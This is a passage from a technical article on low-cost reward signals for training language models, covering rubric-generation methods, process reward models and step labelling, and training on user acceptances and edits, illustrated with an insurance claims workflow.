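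For the training test, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 2,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and a three-billion-parameter policy trained on them. Its score on BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended tasks, rose from 57.8 to 63.7 per cent, compared with 62.0 for rubrics from a single role. On the hard portion of HealthBench, it rose from 25.6 to 32.1, compared with 28.7. Longer rubrics don't seem to explain the benefit, since in a separate test of judging accuracy, pooling five runs of the single-role prompt gave 43.9 per cent, while the five roles gave 51.2.

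This method relies almost entirely on the prompt, but each role also reads a sample answer that the rubric-writing model produces. The researchers chose the roles and wrote their instructions once, so the human effort per prompt is practically zero. The drawback is that the "domain expert" applies whatever standard the model associates with the field. The insurer could add a claims supervisor as a sixth role and put its house rules into the instructions. Somebody would have to write those rules for each workflow, though one page might serve thousands of prompts.

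### Recursive Rubric Decomposition, step by step

Shen and colleagues at Meta developed a more elaborate method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), that also works without references or preference labels. It starts from the observation that a criterion most answers meet does little to distinguish them.

GPT-4o first reads the prompt with eight sample answers, four of its own and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a rubric. Suppose one criterion for the claim letter is "explains the decision". If more than two of the eight samples meet it, the model has to write two narrower criteria, perhaps "names the clause that excludes the pipe" and "explains why the floor is covered when the pipe isn't".

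The method then filters out any new criterion that favours the answers of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those of GPT-4o. A language model also checks for criteria that contradict an existing one or share about 70 per cent or more of its meaning. Splitting and filtering continue until the method has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, a test in which a judge must pick the correct one of two answers, rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round.

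The last step sets the weights. Longer rubrics bring overlapping criteria, and a letter that quotes the exclusion clause will usually also name it, so an equal-weight rubric counts nearly the same merit twice. RRD measures this overlap from the criteria's scores on unlabelled answers and uses the weights

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of criteria varies together, and 1 is a list of ones. Take three criteria with equal variance, two with a correlation of 0.8 and one unrelated to either. The unrelated criterion gets a weight of 1 and the overlapping ones get 1/√1.8, or about 0.75 each. Together the overlapping pair counts for 1.49 instead of 2, so the method reduces double counting without removing it.

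The reason for caring about overlap comes from a bound on the judge's error. If each of m criteria votes for one of two answers, with an average edge μ towards the better one, noise of variance σ² and correlation ρ between the noise in any two votes, then with equal weights

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−m μ² / (2σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Suppose μ²/σ² is 0.2. With independent noise, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 0.50 to 0.14. With a correlation of 0.3, the bound falls only from 0.78 to 0.74, so the extra criteria barely help. This assumes that μ is positive, meaning that every criterion points in the right direction on average. Adding a criterion that points the wrong way makes the judge worse.

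Fu and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately keep criteria with nearly the same meaning, because agreement between roles may show that a criterion is important. Agreement among five different people would be a good reason to keep them, but the five roles are one model following five sets of instructions, so much of their agreement may come from tendencies the roles share.

Shen and colleagues compared several kinds of rubric on JudgeBench and PPE, using GPT-4o as the judge. PPE is a collection of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

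| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD with equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD with overlap-adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench came from showing the rubric writer some sample answers. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs and a sampling error of roughly 2.5 points, so the differences there between versions of RRD are hard to interpret. But on PPE, which is larger and therefore more reliable, the simpler rubrics did worse than no rubric, and only RRD did better. The adjusted weights added 2.5 points on PPE, which is some evidence for treating overlap as double counting.

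The knowledge in these rubrics may come from the sample answers. In one of the team's checks, accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3 per cent when all the samples came from GPT-4o and 72.4 per cent when they all came from Gemini. Since one answer in every JudgeBench pair is objectively correct, a plausible explanation is that Gemini's samples more often contained the right solution and so worked as unofficial reference answers. No outside model, though, can be relied on to know the right answer under this insurer's rules.

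The filter against weak models also relies on the assumption that people prefer a stronger model's answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, especially where people want caution, brevity or honest uncertainty. They recommend switching the filter off in such cases or replacing it with other checks. A claims department values all three, so it would lose the method's main safeguard against criteria that reward worse answers, unless adjusters checked the criteria instead.

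In training, RRD raised the reward of a four-billion-parameter policy by up to 160 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for earlier rubric methods. Each method's reward seems to come from its own rubrics, so these percentages can't be compared directly. Outside tests are easier to interpret. With RRD, the policy went from 77.9 to 82.8 per cent on BiGGen Bench and from 55.9 to 61.7 on the hard portion of HealthBench. With rubrics written in one pass from sample answers, it reached 79.2 and 59.3. Results for a second policy were similar, with RRD two to four points ahead of the one-pass rubrics. The gain is useful and required no additional human work, but it is far smaller than one would expect from the reward curves.

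Repeated splitting can also produce a rubric that no longer fits the task. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a service that speeds up websites. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The final one has 30, including criteria for an analogy, case studies, an outline of the process, precise dollar amounts and the specific technologies involved. The word limit and the ban on jargon are gone, leaving one vague criterion about concise language. Two other criteria reward mentioning search-engine rankings, so the overlap filter missed an obvious case. A policy that satisfied this rubric would write a long email, and anyone who compared the rubric with the request would notice the problem within a minute.

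### Revising the rubric while the policy changes

The methods described so far produce a prompt's rubric without using the policy's behavior during training, so the policy may learn a trick that no criterion covers. To address this, other methods derive criteria from the policy's current outputs. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei et al., 2025), for example, draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers. If the policy began writing claim letters that praised themselves halfway through training, comparing one with a plainer letter could reveal the habit without an adjuster having to predict it.

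Published scores for OnlineRubrics are mixed. In a comparison that Xu and colleagues compiled, the method raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that compares answers with those of a fixed model, from 33.5 to 55.0 per cent. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the advantage of longer answers, the score fell from 36.2 to 30.4. The figures come from different papers, so differences in procedure may explain part of the gap, but most likely much of the improvement came from longer answers. Revising the criteria didn't prevent the padding that also affects fixed rubrics.

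A model can detect that this week's letters cite more clauses than last week's, but it needs an outside standard to decide whether the rubric should reward or penalise the change. The model could sensibly propose a few criteria based on recent changes, and an adjuster could accept or reject them. That would save the adjuster most of the reading and writing, though somebody would still have to review the criteria in every workflow. As with Rubric Dropout, all drafts for the same prompt would have to be scored against the same version of the rubric.

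### Stretching about 100 expert judgements

The Vanguard team, Bansal and colleagues, tried to get as much as possible out of a small number of human judgements. People graded roughly 100 query rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned those explanations into a four-item rubric.

The experts' reasons make such a small sample useful. A low grade on its own could have many causes, and 100 grades are far too few to train a reward model to infer the right one. A reason such as "the rewrite drops the year" identifies a fault that a judge can look for in every later rewrite. Because the experts were reacting to real outputs, they could also mention faults they wouldn't have listed in advance.

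The team's case for a graded score, instead of pass or fail, rests on how often pass/fail groups tie. If each of G outputs passes with probability p, they all get the same score with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

This explains the earlier figure of 43 per cent for a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight. The waste is greatest on very hard or very easy prompts. It is 92 per cent at a success rate of 0.01 and under 1 per cent at 0.5. Sampling 16 outputs instead of eight would cut the 43 per cent to 19 per cent, but would require twice as much generating and grading.

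The actual waste was much greater. Only 6.5 per cent of the team's pass/fail groups had any difference in score, compared with the 57 per cent expected at a success rate of 0.1. For most questions, either nearly all the rewrites must have passed or nearly all must have failed. Larger groups would help little, because another eight rewrites of the same question would mostly get the same result.

Scores differed in about 44 per cent of groups with the full graded reward, only slightly more than the 41.4 per cent with the search-based part without the expert criteria. The team reports retrieval gains of up to 6 per cent, but the top-three measure described earlier rose by only about two percentage points.

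The search-based part also depends on the public dataset's gold answer strings for about 79,000 training questions. A company training the same kind of model on its own documents would have to produce such answers itself or train on far fewer questions. At one minute per answer, 79,000 answers would take about 1,300 hours, compared with perhaps a day or two for the 100 graded pairs.

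## Process reward models and the cost of labelling steps

Rubrics usually score a finished output, so a low score for a claim letter doesn't show which of the agent's steps went wrong. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so training can discourage the faulty one, but a developer first needs labelled steps to train the PRM.

The best-tested methods for labelling steps without people come from mathematics. They rely on problems with known answers, a strong judge, or both, so an insurer can't simply copy them.

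### What people marked in PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) presents PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, which was built at OpenAI. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with each step on its own line. Labellers read the steps in order and marked each one positive, neutral or negative. Under their instructions, a neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any step that fits neither description is negative.

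The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. It then removed quality-control labels and labels from tasks the labeller couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If each label took a minute, the original set would have taken about 18,000 hours, or ten years of one person's work, for a single kind of task.

To make good use of this time, the team mostly showed labellers convincing wrong answers, which were solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so a label there was likely to correct something. Labelling took place in ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM before each new round and used it to choose the solutions. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the labellers, a similar method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient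 as choosing solutions at random. The method works only if a program can detect that the final answer is wrong.

Labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues point out that, when there is no easy final answer to check, this takes about as much work as grading whole solutions, because a person has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong. The same should hold for an adjuster who reviews an agent's run, since recording where an error happened takes only a few more seconds once the adjuster has found it. Step labels require much more human work than automatic answer-matching, but the difference is much smaller when the alternative is a careful human review.

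The team tested its PRM by having it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was right for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM chose a correct solution out of 100 for 72.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The team therefore ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels instead of people. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. Earlier work on grade-school problems had found little difference between them, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that work using fewer step labels. All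 of these results concern picking solutions, since the team deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a language model and a known answer. They define a good step as one from which it is possible to reach the right answer. To test a step, a model called the completer continues the solution from that point N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a probability by repeated random sampling. It gives two possible labels:

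soft label = completions that reach the known answer / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches it, otherwise 0

Suppose the completer continues eight times from the fourth step of a solution, and three of the continuations reach the known answer. The step's soft label is 3/8, and its hard label is 1. Labelling every step of a ten-step solution this way takes 80 completions.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions with N = 8 and no human step labellers. It then trained a PRM on the hard labels and used it to reward a policy, Mistral-7B, after each step. The policy's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. Rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8 and 31.3 per cent respectively, so about three-fifths of the improvement required no step labels.

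The step labels also became somewhat less useful as the policy improved. Before this training, using the PRM to choose among the policy's solutions to MATH problems worked better than a majority vote (37.3 against 35.1 per cent). Afterwards it worked slightly worse (41.1 against 42.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that the first PRM was too weak to supervise the stronger policy, and leave repeated rounds to future work. With automatic labels, another round would require more computing but no more human labelling.

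Human labels can also suit one model's writing better than another's. Math-Shepherd reports that its automatic labels trained a better PRM than PRM800K's human labels did in tests on MATH. It attributes this partly to having four times as much data and partly to PRM800K's labellers having read GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models in the test. An insurer that paid for step labels on one model's runs might find them less useful after switching to another.

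### Why the labels are noisy

A Monte Carlo label depends on the completer's ability as well as the step's correctness. A strong completer may correct a mistake in the step and still reach the right answer, so the step gets a good label. A weak completer may fail every time even when the step is correct, which results in a bad label.

The hard label makes this easy to calculate. If the completer reaches the answer from a given step with probability q, then

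P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If the completer succeeds from a given step one time in ten (q = 0.1), the step has a 57 per cent chance of passing with 8 completions (N = 8). The chance is the same whether the step is wrong and the completer sometimes recovers, or the step is right but the problem is very hard, so the label can't separate the two cases. A wrong step would be mislabelled 57 per cent of the time and a right step 43 per cent of the time. Sampling 16 completions would raise the chance of passing to 81 per cent, so right steps would be mislabelled less often and wrong steps more often.

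Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school maths solutions by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell as they sampled more, apparently because more wrong steps were labelled correct. They also found that a completer made markedly worse labels when it had not been trained on the questions being labelled. Someone who wants step labels for a new kind of work probably has no completer trained on it.

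The labels are much less accurate on harder material. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K. Across seven models, accuracy was between 61.0 and 66.5 per cent, and the larger general models did no better than the small mathematical ones. Wang and colleagues' figure of 86 per cent was probably higher because they used grade-school arithmetic rather than competition problems, though their sample was also very small.

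### Monte Carlo labels, a judge and people compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained PRMs on labels from three sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with an LLM judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and took human labels from PRM800K.

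The main test was ProcessBench, a collection of about 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A PRM has to find that step or classify the solution as correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its success rates on flawed and on correct solutions, so a PRM can't do well by classifying every solution as correct. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test, the Monte Carlo PRM found the first error in 12.1 per cent of flawed solutions and correctly classified 54.4 per cent of those without errors, for an F1 of 19.8.

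| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Grade-school part | Hardest part | Right answer when picking from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels did best overall at locating errors, despite using less than a third as much data and only problems from MATH. The Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school problems but far worse on hard ones, as expected if completers often fail after correct steps. The comparison between Monte Carlo and the judge is cleaner because both labelled the same solutions. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, has different problems and solutions from a different model, so some of its advantage may not come from the human labels.

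The order reverses in the last column, which shows how often a PRM picked a solution with the right final answer from a set of eight. The Monte Carlo PRM did best, though none of the three matched a majority vote (66.2 per cent). This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they tested by picking solutions. The Qwen team's explanation is that models often reach right answers through faulty steps, and more often on harder problems. A PRM that correctly marks such a solution down scores worse on this test.

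The difference matters for an insurer because a claims agent could apply the wrong clause but still reach the right payment, and its letter would give the customer a false reason. The Qwen team tested PRMs on solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the wrong step in 3.8 per cent of cases on average, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2 per cent. Several PRMs from other developers gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40 per cent of solutions, which suggests that they had in practice become outcome graders.

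Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to what the label estimates. A person marking a step judges whether that step is correct, whereas a Monte Carlo label predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed. This difference also affects how a developer should combine the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them estimates the chance that the whole solution is correct, so ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60. But if each score estimates the chance of eventual success, multiplying counts the same risk again at every step. Four steps at 0.5 would give 0.06, even though the solution still has a 50 per cent chance of success after the fourth. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, the team got better results by using only the last step's score.

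### Cheaper and cleaner labels

The Qwen team's fix was to keep a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A PRM trained on a larger set, filtered in the same way, scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels. No human labelled any steps for it, but the method needed the judge and about 500,000 problems with known answers.

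Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, dropped the completions and tried to use the judge sparingly. Their method, ActPRM, gives one PRM many output heads, which are small prediction layers that start from different random values. It sends a solution to the judge, QwQ-32B, only if the heads' scores are uncertain for some step up to the first suspected error. In the best version, a step counted as uncertain if the heads' average score was between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the heads disagreed enough that their standard deviation exceeded 0.005.

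On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM used half the labels and matched the score from labelling everything. The team then applied it to about 1.06 million more solutions, sent 563,030 of them to the judge, and reached 75.0 on ProcessBench. The team reports that this annotation cost 6 per cent as much as the annotation for the Qwen team's PRM.

That figure is an estimate of the tokens that models generated, and neither project paid people to label steps. Most of the reduction comes from avoiding Monte Carlo estimation. By the team's averages, a solution has 8.8 steps and 625 tokens, so eight completions from every step produce about 22,000 tokens, while one reading by the judge produces about 1,900. If ActPRM had sent every solution in its pools to the judge, it would still have used only about 11 per cent of the Qwen team's tokens. Choosing the doubtful solutions cut that roughly in half,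 which is useful but a smaller reduction than the headline figure.

The same selection could save human time if adjusters replaced the judge and read only the runs with a doubtful step. But it would miss steps that the PRM is confidently wrong about, and a policy in training will tend to produce exactly the steps that the PRM wrongly approves. The convincing wrong answers in PRM800K helped catch confident errors, but identifying them requires a known answer. Without one, the insurer would have to add some randomly chosen runs to the doubtful ones.

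Duan and colleagues also report that 100,000 judge-labelled solutions, each to a different problem, trained a better PRM (67.3) than PRM800K (57.5), which has many more labels but covers only about 12,000 problems. They attribute the difference to the variety of problems. The two sets also differ in who labelled them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Still, it would be sensible for an insurer to label one run from each of many claims before labelling many runs of the same claim.

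In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for Monte Carlo labelling, without using a judge. They first measured how often a model solves each question from the start, which they call its self-confidence. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated in questions the model rarely solves. Labels were more accurate on questions it often solves, and the wrong ones tended to place the first error a few steps too late, because a capable model can recover from an error for a while before it fails.

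SCAN therefore labels steps only in solutions that reached a wrong answer on questions the model usually gets right. Solutions with right answers go into the training set with every step marked correct. Near the suspected error, the method replaces the hard label with the soft label divided by the self-confidence, capped at 1. If the model solves a question 75 per cent of the time from the start, and three of eight completions from a certain step succeed, the label becomes 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. The division is meant to make labels from strong and weak completers comparable.

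With completions from three small models, the PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for PRM800K, and producing the data took about 375 GPU hours. The team estimates that the method uses 6 per cent of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling, which coincidentally matches ActPRM's computing figure. The human labels still gave better results on olympiad problems (50.7 against 45.9), as one would expect when the method skips questions that are hard for its completer. In a new workflow, the insurer may most want a grader for the hard cases.

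Xie and colleagues handle the two kinds of error separately. To catch wrong steps that pass, they use a small language model to check each successful completion for a later step that explicitly corrects the one being labelled. If it finds one, the completion no longer counts in the step's favour. To catch right steps that fail, they use the PRM to score every step again after a first round of training. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. With a threshold of 0.5, a step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.8 would get the label 0.8 in the next round.

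The first correction raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3, and the repeated relabelling raised it to 57.4. The second gain is a little surprising, because the team justifies letting the PRM override the corrected labels by describing them as low in noise, yet they matched human judgements on only 67 to 71 per cent of steps. The method evidently works on these problems, but a PRM that had learned a mistaken standard for claims would override correct labels with the same confidence.

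The following table shows what each method used. All the PRMs in it have seven billion parameters and started from Qwen's mathematical models.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Known answers? | Judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, PRM800K | 56.5 | Yes, to select solutions and help labellers | No |
| Monte Carlo, Zhang and colleagues | 40.1 | Yes | No |
| Monte Carlo and judge in agreement, Zhang and colleagues | 73.5 | Yes | Yes, 72 billion parameters |
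| Selected solutions, Duan and colleagues | 75.0 | No | Yes, 32 billion parameters |
| Self-confidence, Ding and colleagues | 59.1 | Yes | No |
| Noise-aware learning, Xie and colleagues | 57.4 | Yes | Yes, seven billion parameters |

The two highest scores come from methods with a strong judge. QwQ-32B, the judge behind ActPRM, scores 81.6 on the same test when prompted to find the error, so the PRM is largely a copy of its judge that is cheaper to run. This works well in mathematics, where general models have become capable graders and developers can use ProcessBench's human labels to check a judge before relying on it. To check a judge on claims, an insurer would first need its adjusters to mark the first wrong step in a few hundred runs.

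The methods also depend on a supply of suitable problems, which they take from MATH, GSM8K and the large public collection NuminaMath. Ding and colleagues found that MATH gave better results than the alternatives because of its difficulty and quality. Other people had curated these problems years earlier, and the projects used them for free.

An even cheaper approach is to train on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions and derive step scores from the resulting model. In the Qwen team's tests, two such PRMs, called EurusPRM, scored about 31 on ProcessBench, no better than the early Monte Carlo models.

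### Steps in office work

Monte Carlo labelling is hard to apply at the insurer because there may be no final answer to match. The claims system does record the approved payment, so a program could check whether completions from the step "finds the exclusion" reach the right sum. However, it would also approve an agent that found the wrong clause and got the right sum by luck. The letter has no single right version, so a judge with a rubric would have to score every completion, and the step labels would then contain the judge's errors as well as the completer's.

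Completions also require going back to an earlier point and trying again. In mathematics this takes only computing, since the earlier steps are text. But a claims agent may already have emailed the customer or issued a payment, and the insurer can't send the same person eight versions of an email to find out which works best. The insurer could build a test copy of its claims system and restore it before each attempt, which would work for looking up contracts and calculating sums. But the insurer would still need simulated customers, and someone would have to check that they behave like real ones.

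The definition of a step is also unclear. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put one step on each line, and the Qwen team split solutions at blank lines. For an agent, a step could be a click, a call to a database, or a whole subtask such as establishing what the contract covers. The choice changes both the cost and the meaning of the labels. Labelling forty clicks with eight completions each would take 320 completions, and few clicks are right or wrong on their own. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of an agent's individual actions isn't clear-cut, so existing methods estimate it from the eventual outcome.

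When the answer is missing, a judge can label the steps directly instead. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching documents, again with QwQ-32B as the judge. The research team labelled 50 runs itself by the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 84 per cent of steps.

That sounds high, but part of any such agreement is luck. If two labellers each approved 80 per cent of steps at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with

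kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With an expected agreement of 68 per cent, an observed 84 per cent would be a kappa of only 0.5.

*PRO-Step* reports kappa by type of step in what appears to be a second audit, done by a leading model instead of people. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The team attributes the low figure for reasoning to the subjective criterion used, which was whether a passage contributed new useful information. It adds that reasoning made up only 10 per cent of the audited steps and that the other labels matter more for its PRM. That may be fair for question answering, where the final answer is a short fact, but in an insurance claim the step most worth grading is often a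 piece of reasoning, such as whether a slow leak counts as sudden damage.

More detailed criteria might help. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to several subjects, sorts steps into good, OK and bad using criteria that amount to a rubric for a single step. A good step is correct, easy to verify, appropriate after the steps before it, and takes a sensible direction, even if that direction later proves wrong. A correct step that adds little is only OK. These criteria don't mention a final answer, so a judge could apply them to a claims agent with small changes. Whoever adapted them would have to define "appropriate" for claims work, for example by requiring the agent to read the exclusions before it calculates a payment. This is rubric writing again, and it needs the same evidence about the insurer's standard. Each workflow would also need its own version because each has different steps.

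Programs can check some steps without a judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives checks from the types of input and output declared for each operation. In the insurer's case, a program could confirm that the contract lookup returned a contract with the right policy number and that the payment was a sum of money below the policy's limit. Programmers write these declarations once per operation, and several workflows can share them. The checks make it harder for the agent to win credit with persuasive wording, but they don't show whether it relied on the right clause.

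Another way to get labels without labellers is to build the steps from formal rules. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), each step consists of supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion, and the data include chains with and without errors. Each step is labelled by whether it is valid given what came before, so no one has to read the step to label it. Software then translates the chains into ordinary language. An insurer could write "the contract excludes wear" and "this pipe is worn" as facts and generate thousands of labelled arguments from them. But someone would first have to put the contract into formal rules, and deliberately inserted errors may not resemble those a claims agent makes.

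If none of these substitutes is good enough, people have to label the runs. An adjuster who marks 1,000 ten-step runs of one workflow at a minute per step needs about 167 hours. That is nearly three times the 60 hours that *FinEvo-Bench* spent on each scene's shared rubric, tasks and reference answers. At that rate, 200 workflows would take over 33,000 hours. The figure of 1,000 runs is a guess, and it is small compared with the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K.

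Having a model label the steps first and an adjuster correct its mistakes should reduce the effort, but by less than the agreement figures suggest. If the model labels 84 per cent of steps correctly, the adjuster has to change only 16 per cent, but must still read every step to find them unless some signal identifies the doubtful ones. That signal could be disagreement between PRM heads or evidence the work already produces, such as a user's reply to the agent.

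### Steps that labellers can't follow

All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, but people also mislabel steps, especially when they don't understand them. The PRM800K team had candidates label 30 problems on which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong, and admitted those who agreed with these marks at least 75 per cent of the time. It mixed more such problems into the later work and removed labellers whose quality slipped too far. It also gave labellers the final answer to each problem, because this sometimes helped them resolve their own misunderstandings.

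Even so, labellers couldn't complete the task on some steps, and the team excluded those labels from training. This was reasonable, but it leaves the least data where the mathematics is hardest to follow. As models improve, more of their steps will be that hard to follow, and a PRM trained only on steps that people could judge has to extrapolate to them.

One reply is to require work that people can check. Under the PRM800K instructions, a step already counts as negative if its computations are hard to verify, and *VersaPRM* likewise marks a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort. Lightman and colleagues argue more generally that rewarding steps people endorse makes reasoning easier to interpret and is safer than rewarding outcomes alone. But a correct step that is hard to check then gets the same label as a wrong one. A claims agent that drew a sound conclusion from a 50-page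 engineering report would lose credit unless it broke the argument into small pieces with page references. An insurer might want that, since an adjuster has to approve the result, but in other work this labelling rule could train the model to avoid valuable steps.

A second reply is to have a stronger model judge instead. When the Qwen team prompted general models to find the errors in ProcessBench, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9. Newer models are probably better still. But people labelled ProcessBench too, so if a model found a real error they had missed, the test would count it as a mistake. A high score therefore can't establish that a model judges better than people do.

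Monte Carlo labels avoid the problem differently, because nobody has to understand a step to see whether it leads to a known answer. They are most useful when labellers can't follow the reasoning but the result is easy to test. Their weakness, as already measured, is that a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also mentions recent work that trains step graders with formal verification tools instead of human annotation. This approach catches invalid logic but requires steps that a program can check.

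Wang and colleagues suggest combining human and automatic labels. For claims, a judge could label every step and pass the disputed ones to an adjuster, along with its reasons. Seeing those reasons should help when the adjuster has overlooked something, but could mislead the adjuster when the judge is wrong but persuasive. It would therefore be worth having a few adjusters label the same steps without seeing the judge's view.

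Labelling steps in office work is often hard because labellers lack context, more than because the reasoning is difficult. A labeller who sees only the agent's log can't know that the customer mentioned an earlier leak on the phone, or that a supervisor agreed to an exception last week. Screening tests for labellers don't supply that information. The insurer would have to give labellers the whole file, or use the adjuster who handled the claim, whose time is the most expensive and the hardest to get.

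## Approvals, rejections and edits as rewards

An insurance adjuster who uses an agent to draft letters sends each draft as it is, corrects it first or discards it. These choices are by-product signals, meaning evidence of quality that people leave behind while doing their own work. Software can log them at almost no cost, and the adjuster has the whole claim file at hand, which a hired labeller lacks. If such signals were good enough to train on, nobody would have to write a rubric or label runs for each new workflow. But adjusters approve and edit letters to get through the day's claims, so training on their choices may reward things the insurer doesn't want.

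### A reward from the Tab key

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used the simplest such signal on a very large scale. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

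0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns an average reward of 0.15. At 10 per cent it loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The break-even point is 25 per cent, but the developer can change it. For any threshold t, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection gives an expected reward of p − t, where p is the chance of acceptance. An insurer whose adjusters hated reading bad drafts could set t at 0.6, and the agent would learn to offer a draft only when its chance of approval was above 60 per cent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

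The update raises the probability of suggestions that earned a positive reward and lowers it for those that earned a negative one:

gradient = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes this suggestion more likely. The formula needs on-policy data, meaning suggestions from the current model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to its users and collects their choices afresh. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

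Few organisations could match that pace. The Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per cycle. An insurer that drafts 1,000 letters a day would need 68 years to reach 25 million. It could manage with far fewer, but it would probably have to gather approvals for weeks between updates, or reuse choices that adjusters made about an older model's drafts.

The company reports that the trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both models received the same number of requests, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer unwanted suggestions.

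Code completion is also a favourable case for using approvals and rejections as rewards, because a suggestion is usually short and the programmer already knows what they were about to type, so they can judge it quickly. A claim letter, by contrast, takes minutes to check, and a rejection doesn't show whether the sum, the clause or the tone was wrong.

### Learning from an edit that isn't perfect

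An edit shows what the adjuster wanted instead. The edited letter may be an unreliable reference answer, though, because an adjuster with a customer waiting may correct the clause and leave a clumsy paragraph alone.

Coactive learning needs a weaker assumption. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, who mention insurance adjusters' reports as a possible use, assume only that the edited text is better than the draft on average. They measure how informative an edit is by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

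R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y) ≥ α [R*(x, y*) − R*(x, y)] − ξ

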